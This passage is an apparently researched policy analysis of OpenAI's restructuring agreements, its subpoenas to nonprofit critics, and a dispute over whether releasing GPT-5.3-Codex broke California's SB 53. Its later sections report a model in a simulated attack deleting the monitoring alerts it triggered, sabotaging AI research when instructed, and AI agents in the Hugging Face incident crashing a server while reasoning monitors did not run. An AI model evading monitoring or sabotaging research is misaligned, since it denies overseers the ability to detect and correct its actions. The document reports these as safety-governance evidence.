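| Power for the nonprofit to dismiss the PBC's directors and executives | Directors only |
| Protection of the nonprofit's powers from amendment or dilution | The PBC needs the nonprofit's approval, and the states get notice |
| Staff and a budget for the nonprofit's board | The PBC must supply reasonable staff and resources free of charge |
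| Prompt information for the board | The safety committee's chair can attend PBC meetings and receives the directors' information |
| A board majority with no personal interest in the company | A majority of independent PBC directors, as judged by the PBC's board |
| Removal of directors who had undermined the integrity of the decision to restructure | None |
| Profit caps and nonprofit ownership of AGI | None |

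The clause on directors' duties is the strongest evidence of the coalition's influence. On 12 May 2025 Not For Private Gain (2025) asked the attorneys general to have such a duty written into the PBC's certificate. Three days later, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the directors would have to balance the mission against other interests. By October the certificate contained a version of the clause. Delaware law does not impose such a duty by default and OpenAI had not offered it in May, so someone probably pressed for it during the summer.

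The states could also have thought of it themselves. Jennings's office says that protecting the safety mission from the PBC's financial interests was one of her aims from the start of her review, as it would be for almost any regulator of charities. The coalition had cited section 102(b)(1) of Delaware's corporation law for its clause, whereas the states relied on section 141(a) and limited the duty to safety and security. The states' lawyers evidently did their own drafting, though they may have started from the coalition's idea.

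The letters are less likely to have influenced the decision to give the nonprofit power over the PBC's directors. OpenAI's lawyers had already offered that power in May, and the *Financial Times* had reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. So even before the petition and the open letter, OpenAI's leaders had their own reason to let the nonprofit choose directors. Not For Private Gain pointed out that if the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the company, this power chiefly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

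The letters also seem to have had little influence on the safety committee's power to halt releases. The committee existed before the restructuring, and neither of the coalition's lists of requests mentioned it. The states, or OpenAI itself, probably chose to build on the existing committee.

Delaware had plenty of its own expertise. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis supported the state's fraud and consumer protection director, Owen Lefkon, in the talks with OpenAI. These advisers could have proposed most of the ordinary governance terms, such as independent directors and conflict-of-interest rules, without advocates' help. They had few precedents for the other terms. Jennings's spokesman said that the state seldom intervened in a corporation's charter, and that those cases usually involved nonprofit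 hospitals. A detailed public letter from corporate law professors and former employees may have been more useful than usual because the area was unfamiliar.

OpenAI's investors gave the attorneys general much of their bargaining power. Two large funding rounds depended on the restructuring, so each month of review brought OpenAI closer to losing funding. That helps explain why OpenAI accepted conditions, but not why the conditions concerned safety, since investors mainly wanted ordinary shares without caps. Musk's lawsuit also gave OpenAI a reason to keep the nonprofit in control, because doing so weakened the argument that it was abandoning its charity. But the suit did not require a safety committee or a particular duty for directors.

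A third source of pressure, the deaths of people who had used ChatGPT, was directly about safety. In September 2025 Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI about two cases. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself. In Connecticut, a man had killed his mother and himself after the chatbot allegedly reinforced his delusions about her. The attorneys general called the deaths "unacceptable" and met OpenAI's senior lawyers that week, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*. They asked for more information about the company's safety precautions. Bonta wanted a response within days or weeks, but left OpenAI to decide how to make ChatGPT safer.

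These deaths almost certainly explain the promise in the agreements to keep reducing risks to teenagers, which Not For Private Gain had not requested. They may also have made the attorneys general less willing to approve a deal that did not put safety first. The letter came less than two months before the agreements, when the terms were still open. Parents who sued over a child's death may have influenced the safety terms as much as people who wrote about AGI, though the specific duty on directors looks more like a response to the coalition's request than to chatbot harms.

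The coalition probably improved the agreements slightly, mainly by explaining clearly to the states what a PBC's directors would otherwise owe to shareholders. OpenAI's restructuring would probably have come with conditions even without the coalition. Drafts or correspondence from the summer of 2025 could show where the clause on directors came from, but neither state has published them.

### Improvement or failure

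In November 2025 Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" over OpenAI's original proposal, which would have left the nonprofit with no control, but maintained that it was still contrary to the charitable mission. Ten months later, some of the same advocates described the restructuring as a major loss for the public. The two judgements are compatible because the second compares the deal with OpenAI's previous structure.

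EyesOnOpenAI judged the deal a failure because, in its view, Bonta had let OpenAI restructure without adequately protecting the nonprofit's mission or assets. It wanted an independent charity to control those assets, which the agreements did not provide for. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company.

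Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 partly answers Weissman. He said that the safety committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model and had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that the company had not resisted. This is the best public evidence that the nonprofit uses its power, but Kolter did not give enough detail to show whether the delays were long or the risks serious.

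In a May 2026 letter to Bonta, EyesOnOpenAI drew other conclusions from the trial. The coalition said the evidence showed OpenAI's leaders judging the company's structure by what they personally stood to gain. It also cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives as a reason to ask whether Microsoft had picked the board. It asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and for a review of the board's independence. Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta. If proven, that would matter because Bonta's non-objection depended on having all the material facts.

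The coalition wrote again later that month about Cerebras, a chip company from which OpenAI had agreed to buy computing equipment. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Cerebras's website listed Altman, Greg Brockman, the OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever as investors. The coalition called this evidence of self-dealing, in which a charity's directors approve a transaction that benefits themselves. It asked Bonta to investigate the contract, find out whether OpenAI had hidden details from his office and compel the company to hand over documents.

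Those investments alone do not prove that anyone broke the law. California's rules allow such transactions if the board follows certain procedures, and OpenAI might have needed the equipment anyway. Whether the transactions were legal depends partly on whether the interested directors disclosed their shares and stayed out of the decision. Bonta could find that out and the coalition could not, so the request was well suited to an attorney general. It was also narrower than the demand for a new valuation, which would have required Bonta to question a deal he had approved seven months earlier.

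### OpenAI's compliance

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, two of the groups behind Not For Private Gain, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in early September 2026. They are not neutral, as Legal Advocates sued OpenAI later that month, but they judged each of the 20 commitments separately and rated five as met and eight as presumably met. They considered three potentially breached and one partly met, and could not yet judge the remaining three.

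The eight "presumed" ratings mostly reflect a lack of information. OpenAI probably holds the required meetings with the attorneys general, for example, but neither side has published anything about them. The attorneys general knew more than the public did, and they may have raised objections in private.

The three possible breaches are also open to dispute. The groups doubted that directors were considering only the mission in safety decisions, mainly because of the Hugging Face incident. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed cyber tests three days later. These look like poor decisions, but they could have been misjudgements, and the agreement prohibits only poor safety decisions that come from commercial pressure.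 It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warning signs.

The groups also questioned whether the nonprofit had enough resources and whether most directors were truly independent. OpenAI meets a narrow definition of independence because Altman is the only director who works for the company, but several others run businesses that are important customers or have interests in the industry.

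In November 2025 Not For Private Gain had named five signs that would show whether OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously. By September 2026 the record was poor:

- **Separate loyalties:** OpenAI had not explained how directors who sit on both boards keep their duties apart. In July it added two more such directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies are OpenAI customers.
- **A new nonprofit director with relevant expertise:** OpenAI had not named one. The agreements required a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026.
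- **An independent chief executive for the nonprofit:** the post was still vacant.
- **Resources for the safety committee:** there was no public sign of any staff dedicated to helping its part-time members oversee the company.
- **Transparency:** OpenAI had not published the terms of the warrant or the committee's powers. Its first annual report on the mission was due that autumn.

The nonprofit had done more about its philanthropy. It had committed $25 billion to health and to resilience against AI's risks, without saying when it would spend the money, and had hired experienced people to lead both programmes. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of its stake. A private foundation would have to pay out roughly 5 percent, or $10 billion, but the nonprofit remains a public charity, so that rule does not apply to it.

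Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's legal role. But the agreements give the nonprofit's safety committee the power to overrule the PBC. As far as the public knows, the nonprofit had hired people to give money away before it hired anyone to help that committee.

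## OpenAI's subpoenas to its nonprofit critics

In August 2025, while California and Delaware were still reviewing its restructuring, OpenAI began subpoenaing nonprofits that opposed the plan. It issued the subpoenas in Musk's lawsuit, although none of the groups was a party to the case. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was behind its critics. It also requested a lot of information with no obvious connection to Musk, including one group's communications about SB 53, which was then a bill.

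### How a subpoena to a non-party works

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In a federal lawsuit, either side can send one to people and organisations outside the case. A party's lawyer can issue it without a judge's approval, so a very broad demand may arrive before any court has reviewed it. The material must be relevant to a claim or defence in the case, a test that the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) set out in a separate suit by Musk's companies X and xAI. The work of complying must also be proportionate to the needs of the case. A recipient who ignores a subpoena risks being held in contempt of court.

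The cheapest way to resist a subpoena is to object in writing, normally within 14 days. The recipient can then withhold the disputed documents unless the other side persuades a judge to order their release. The recipient can also ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena, but that means paying for litigation. Lawyers who issue subpoenas must take reasonable steps to avoid imposing undue burden or expense on non-parties, and a judge can penalise those who don't.

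Advocacy groups can also resist subpoenas under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of association. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit shielded a ballot campaign's internal messages because disclosure would discourage people from organising. The party seeking the information can overcome this protection by showing that the information is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere. The protection is much stronger for private discussions of strategy than for emails to legislators or journalists.

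### Who received subpoenas

By 20 October 2025, at least seven nonprofits had disclosed that OpenAI had subpoenaed them, according to Field (2025) in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August.

| Recipient | Earlier role | Date of service |
|---|---|---|
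| Encode, and Calvin personally | Amicus brief in Musk's suit; lobbying for SB 53 | Early August |
| The Midas Project, and its founder Tyler Johnston personally | Open letter to OpenAI and a critical report, *The OpenAI Files* | 19 August |
| Future of Life Institute, and its president Max Tegmark personally | Campaigning on AI risk | Tegmark in August, the institute on 2 October |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Signed the Not For Private Gain letter | Unknown |
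| San Francisco Foundation | Helped lead the April petition to Bonta | Unknown |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Opposed the restructuring | Unknown |
| Ekō, a campaign group | Criticised the restructuring | Unknown |

A sheriff's deputy served Calvin at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that the company's law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Kwon's account may well be true, but what the subpoena demanded matters more than how it was served.

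### What OpenAI asked for

Kwon published OpenAI's nine requests to Calvin to show that they were about Musk. *OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger thezvi that strongly criticizes the company, reproduces them in full. Six of the nine concern Musk, his associates or bids for OpenAI. They cover any role he had in founding Encode, any money he gave it directly or indirectly, any coordination with him, Meta or the Future of Life Institute over OpenAI, any role he had in the Midas Project's open letter, and his February 2025 bid for OpenAI.

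The other three requests go well beyond him. OpenAI wanted:

- the name of every funder of Encode, with amounts and dates;
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it;
- all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

The request about funders has some justification, since a competitor could give money through an intermediary. But another request already covered Musk's indirect gifts, and a full list would expose donors who had nothing to do with him. The SB 53 request is harder to defend because it mentioned contacts with Musk only as an example and was not limited to them. Legal Advocates reportedly received similar requests about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

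None of the nine requests mentions the attorneys general, but the one about OpenAI's structure was broad enough to cover a group's letters to them, as well as its drafts and meeting notes. Johnston, who received the same request, said complying would have meant listing practically every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. OpenAI was negotiating with both states at the time, and the documents could have shown it what its opponents were telling the attorneys general. That would have been useful to OpenAI whether or not Musk was involved.

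Kwon replied that "all documents" is standard language, and that lawyers on each side then object and negotiate a narrower request. That fairly describes litigation between large companies, but James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that while the approach might suit a fight between X and OpenAI, it was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. OpenAI's lawyers had also shown in the other six requests that they could write one limited to Musk or to takeover bids.

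### The suspicion about Musk

OpenAI had a legal reason to investigate Musk's allies. In counterclaims filed on 9 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of a relentless campaign against it through press attacks, harassing lawsuits and a "sham bid" for its assets. Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled in August that Musk had to face those claims, NDTV reported. If he had secretly paid supposedly independent groups to attack the company, that could have been evidence of that campaign.

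Kwon thought it strange that a safety organisation would side with Musk, and said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. According to The Decoder, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told reporters that the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked who pays them. She wanted to know whether their backers held shares in competitors.

Encode had its own reason to support Musk's motion, which asked a judge to stop a restructuring that Encode thought dangerous. Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode and that its staff had never spoken to him. The closest link on record is that Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk is an adviser, according to a newsletter reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. That might justify asking whether Musk had directed the institute's grants to Encode, but it doesn't justify asking for everything Encode had written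 about a state bill.

The case against the Midas Project was weaker. Kwon described it as one of several groups that had "suddenly" formed after Musk sued. Johnston replied that it was 19 months old, Futurism reported, which means it began in about March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit. Kwon was therefore roughly right about the date, but the group could have started because of the failed attempt to dismiss Altman, which had already led Public Citizen to write to Bonta that January. Johnston told Field that if Musk were paying, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it". Johnston was the group's only employee, and its public tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the previous year.

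Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, said the foundation had already told OpenAI's representatives months earlier, at a meeting about the restructuring, that it had no relationship with Musk. OpenAI was entitled to want more than an informal assurance, but a sworn statement about Musk's money would have provided that with far less burden on the foundation.

### What the court decided

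No judge is known to have ruled on the subpoenas to the nonprofits. Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that Encode sent a formal objection and handed over nothing, and that OpenAI never replied. Kwon similarly said that Calvin's lawyer denied having some of the documents and refused to answer other requests, and that the period for collecting evidence had since closed. Johnston also did not produce everything OpenAI wanted. It is unclear what, if anything, the other groups handed over.

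OpenAI could have asked a judge to compel Encode to comply. Such motions can move quickly. In the Texas case, the judge held a hearing 16 days after X and xAI filed theirs. OpenAI apparently stopped pursuing the documents, which suggests that it didn't need them much or expected to lose. Lawyers often serve broad subpoenas and abandon the ones that meet resistance, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI only wanted to frighten its critics, though they might see it that way.

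The court limited a related part of OpenAI's investigation. The magistrate judge handling disputes over discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, had allowed the company to look into Musk's attempts to acquire it. In August the judge reconsidered, "having seen the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported on 29 August that the judge had for now blocked further discovery about the bid and Meta's part in it.

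Calvin and thezvi both cited the judge's criticism in support of the nonprofits. The criticism helps their case somewhat, because several requests to Encode concerned the bid or Meta. But the dispute was mainly between OpenAI, Musk and Meta. According to Fortune (2025), Meta had objected that OpenAI's request was "overly burdensome" and that any evidence should come from the companies that had joined the bid. The ruling postponed that line of inquiry and did not establish that the subpoenas to nonprofits were improper.

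### What the subpoenas cost

Encode had three full-time employees and found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin estimated saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Nobody has published a figure for the staff time the groups lost, but answering a subpoena in full would have required searching through years of email. Grimmelmann said that complying with the subpoenas and fighting them would both be expensive, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

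After the subpoenas, Johnston tried to insure The Midas Project against legal costs, but every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The lack of insurance may do more lasting damage than a single legal bill, because a small group without it has to weigh each new complaint it considers filing against the chance that one lawsuit will bankrupt it.

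The subpoenas also put confidential sources at risk. The Midas Project had relied on private conversations with former OpenAI employees for *The OpenAI Files*, and it held personal information about people who had signed its open letter. Full compliance would have given all of this to OpenAI. Evidence from one lawsuit can also reach the parties in another. In May 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give testimony from the Musk case to the plaintiffs in separate copyright suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). Courts can restrict who sees a nonprofit's documents, but a former employee thinking of talking to a watchdog may not want to rely on that protection.

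### Dissent at OpenAI and the effect of publicity

The San Francisco Standard first reported on the subpoenas in September 2025. According to Gizmodo's summary, the article focused on the demands for documents about Musk and Meta. Encode had no such documents. Calvin kept quiet about the SB 53 request until the governor had signed the bill because, he told Goldman, he had not wanted the public to see the bill as a fight between Encode and OpenAI. On 10 October he described the request in a widely shared thread on X.

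Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected the same day to how the company was treating the nonprofits, writing that "this doesn't seem great". He said that he spoke only for himself and that doing so might put his career at risk. He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with public evidence and engage productively on bills such as SB 53. He warned against actions that would make the company "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". There is no sign that OpenAI changed its approach as a result. Kwon continued to defend the subpoenas and released the one to Johnston to show that it did not mention SB 53.

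Encode had already refused to produce documents when Calvin posted his thread. The thread gave the groups a large audience for their denial that Musk was funding them, and it made OpenAI defend a request that looked bad in print. But the publicity may also have contributed to the Midas Project's insurance problem, which Futurism attributed to news coverage of the dispute. Bell told Field that the subpoenas were "a bit of a distraction technique" and that the important story was who would control the nonprofit's assets. She had reason to worry, because the attorneys general settled that question less than three weeks after Calvin's thread.

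The subpoenas did not deter the best-known recipients. Encode and Legal Advocates were still scrutinising OpenAI a year later, and Legal Advocates went on to sue it. But people who speak to reporters about a subpoena are likely to be the least intimidated. A donor who stopped giving or a former employee who decided not to talk would leave no public trace, so the subpoenas may have deterred more people than it appears.

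### Whether staying out of court offers protection

Kwon said a third party that "inserts" itself into a lawsuit must expect the usual legal procedures. Encode had inserted itself by filing its amicus brief, and Legal Advocates had a looser connection to the case through Tyler Whitmer, who had signed Encode's motion. The San Francisco Foundation had only petitioned an attorney general, and the Midas Project had published a report and an open letter. OpenAI subpoenaed all four, and its demands to the last two, which had stayed out of court, were similarly broad.

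The same subpoena rules apply to groups that have never filed anything. Encode's brief mainly gave OpenAI a more plausible reason to ask about Encode's links to Musk. Public criticism did not always lead to a subpoena. The Tech Oversight Project, which released *The OpenAI Files* with the Midas Project, had not reported receiving one by October 2025. Public Citizen sent many letters to Bonta but is not among the groups Field named.

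The seven known recipients show that a group can attract a subpoena just by writing to an attorney general while someone else is suing the same company, but they are too few to show how much an amicus brief raises the risk of a subpoena. Such a group would be wise to find a lawyer and buy insurance before sending the letter, and to keep the names of confidential sources out of its email.

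## The complaint that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law

SB 53, the bill that OpenAI had asked about in its subpoena to Encode, became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. In February 2026 The Midas Project, which OpenAI had also subpoenaed, accused the company of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. California has announced no investigation of the release, and the group seems to have made its accusation in public without filing a formal complaint.

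### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to large developers, those whose revenue (including that of affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's online collection of AI laws, requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

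The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The legislature left these decisions to the developer. A developer can choose weak safeguards, but once it has published them, the state can penalise it for not applying them.

The frameworks are about catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

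- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The deaths that Bonta and Jennings raised with OpenAI in September 2025 would not meet this definition. But a developer can break SB 53 without hurting anyone, by failing to follow its own framework. A critic therefore only has to show that a company did not do what it had said it would do, whereas in 2023 CAIDP had to argue that GPT-4 was likely to injure consumers.

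When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about its compliance with its framework. The law excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The law has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so a company that sincerely misread its own rules could still be liable.

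The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If releasing a model without the right safeguards counts as one violation, the fine would be at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

### The safeguards in dispute

OpenAI wrote its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. It rates models for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rates High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

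GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out. The model solved 80 percent of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In one simulation, it found a key in a log file, used it to enter the network's monitoring system, and deleted the alerts its attack had set off.

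OpenAI added several protections against customers using the model for hacking, including automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for some users. But the Midas Project's complaint was about misalignment, the danger that the model itself would act against its developer's wishes. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that, in the group's view, OpenAI did not appear to have put the required misalignment safeguards in place before deployment.

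The disputed wording is in a Preparedness Framework table that lists the risks of a model rated High in cybersecurity and the safeguards it requires. The safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. But in the risks column, the framework warns that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to get around OpenAI's technical restrictions could undermine the company's control of every other risk. Long-range autonomy means being able to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

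The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring the safeguards for any model rated High. OpenAI said they were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI had made this argument before the group's accusation, in a note in the system card released with the model. There it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

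Strictly, the clause governs how OpenAI uses a model inside the company, not whether it may sell the model to customers. Outsiders don't know how many employees were using GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI wrote that it ran a large-scale monitoring system over internal use of its Codex models, which suggests that such use was extensive.

### Which reading is better

OpenAI's reading fits the apparent purpose of the clause. A model that is good at hacking but cannot work alone for long is less likely to escape its developer's control, and the column on risks cites autonomy as part of the concern. The group's reading fits the words better, because OpenAI included the condition in its description of the risk but not in the requirement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which the California Legislature lists as a sponsor of SB 53, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". *OpenAI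 rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from before the dispute, also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, though it wasn't addressing this question.

Another part of the framework supports the group's complaint. It lists claims OpenAI might make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, including that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI is supposed to present such claims, with evidence, in a safeguards report, and an internal advisory group then judges whether they are good enough. OpenAI argued that the safeguards process did not apply because GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, but this part of the framework suggests it should have made that argument within the process.

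The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy doesn't settle the matter. The entry calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model is rated High in any category, but it does so under the heading "Potential response" and doesn't make clear whether the model must also have long-range autonomy.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated it, citing indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts. But OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust way to measure this ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not show that the model lacked the ability. It also said that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

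The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the security firm Irregular found that the model could not solve any of the challenges that tested planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deceptive behaviour, although the model was better than earlier ones at sabotaging AI research when told to.

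This evidence shows that OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties differently. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High. It also could not reliably measure the model's long-range autonomy, but it assumed that the model fell short. The evidence does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex could run a cyberattack on its own.

OpenAI probably didn't have the safeguards. It wrote in the card that its monitoring of internal use was asynchronous, meaning it did not check actions as the model took them, and that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The legal question is therefore mostly whether the framework required the safeguards. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, but a safety framework isn't a contract, and judges are reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear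 rule.

The Midas Project also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. OpenAI had time to check what its framework required for models that reached High in cybersecurity and to clarify any unclear rules. In December 2025 it said it was already planning as though each new model could reach that level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

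### What outsiders could check

The Midas Project needed only the law, the framework and the system card, all public documents, to make its case. It did not need an injured customer or private records. Tyler Johnston had been its only employee the previous autumn, so a very small group can do this kind of work. The group had already published critical comparisons of OpenAI's promises and conduct, but SB 53 gave the state a way to penalise a company for breaking such a promise.

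The case depended on how much OpenAI chose to reveal. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, and a company may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. OpenAI published its High rating, the weaknesses of its monitoring and its doubts about its own framework. A company that published less would have been harder to accuse, which gives companies a reason to disclose less and runs against the law's aim of transparency.

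Employees could supply some of the missing information. Under SB 53, developers may not punish employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Unlike the SEC rule that OpenAI's whistleblowers relied on in 2024, SB 53 protects warnings about safety itself. A covered employee could tell Bonta how widely OpenAI had used GPT-5.3-Codex internally and what safeguards it had. Most employees do other work and are not covered, though California's general whistleblower law still applies to them.

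### The attorney general's answer

Nolan reported only a public allegation by The Midas Project, not a formal complaint to the attorney general. Some websites have claimed that the group filed one, but no filing is publicly known. The group may have written to Bonta privately.

A formal complaint would have given it few extra rights anyway. SB 53 has no procedure for complaining that a company has ignored its framework. Members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but that term covers events such as a model causing deaths or deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, not missing safeguards. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

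Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws on AI transparency and safety, but that it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. It has announced no finding about GPT-5.3-Codex since then. It may have investigated and found no violation, or it may never have investigated, and The Midas Project has no right to be told which. Bonta did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over the Hugging Face incident. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims in that suit, unfair competition and public nuisance.

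That incident made the group's underlying worry look more reasonable. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that, by OpenAI's own later account, the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning had not run on the tests involved. The incident involved different models, so it isn't evidence of whether GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous. But the disputed clause was about safeguards that include monitoring models inside the company.

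### Rewriting the promise

OpenAI had promised to clarify the Preparedness Framework, but according to Not For Private Gain, the April 2025 version was still in force in September 2026. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework, but it gave other reasons: the Hugging Face incident and the possibility that its next model, Astra, would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, one above High.

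In the meantime, on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices align with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that went beyond legal requirements.

Not For Private Gain called the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one. The new framework applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally, and it lacks the earlier commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI said in the Preparedness Framework that it would work with outside evaluators in some circumstances, but in the new document it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

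If California enforces the new framework rather than the old one, the clause about internal deployment that OpenAI and The Midas Project disagreed over may no longer be legally binding. There is no evidence that OpenAI wrote the new document to escape that dispute, and the European code gave it another reason to write one. The effect on a similar complaint would be the same whatever the motive. SB 53 still requires a framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, but a company can meet that requirement with a description much looser than a rule requiring particular safeguards at a particular level.

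The law allows such changes as long as the company publishes the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. It does not require the company to publish them before releasing a model under the new rules, so a company could apparently drop a safeguard, release a model without it and announce the change several weeks later. Johnston told Nolan that SB 53 set a low floor because a company could adopt whatever plan it liked and change it as needed, and that this made a violation especially embarrassing.

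The possibility of penalties also gives companies a reason to promise less. In July 2026, KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute had warned that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. Competition may explain these changes better than SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53, so the company does not always argue for weaker rules. Requirements in the law would also bind its competitors, and OpenAI could not change them by itself.

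### The allegations about later models

In September, Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Fortune story, reported that The Midas Project had since accused OpenAI of ignoring the new framework for three models: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. These too seem to have been public allegations.

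OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI is supposed to give each new model a tier from one to three in every category, and the tier determines the safeguards. The Midas Project said that the system cards for the three models contained neither the tiers nor sections matching the four categories.

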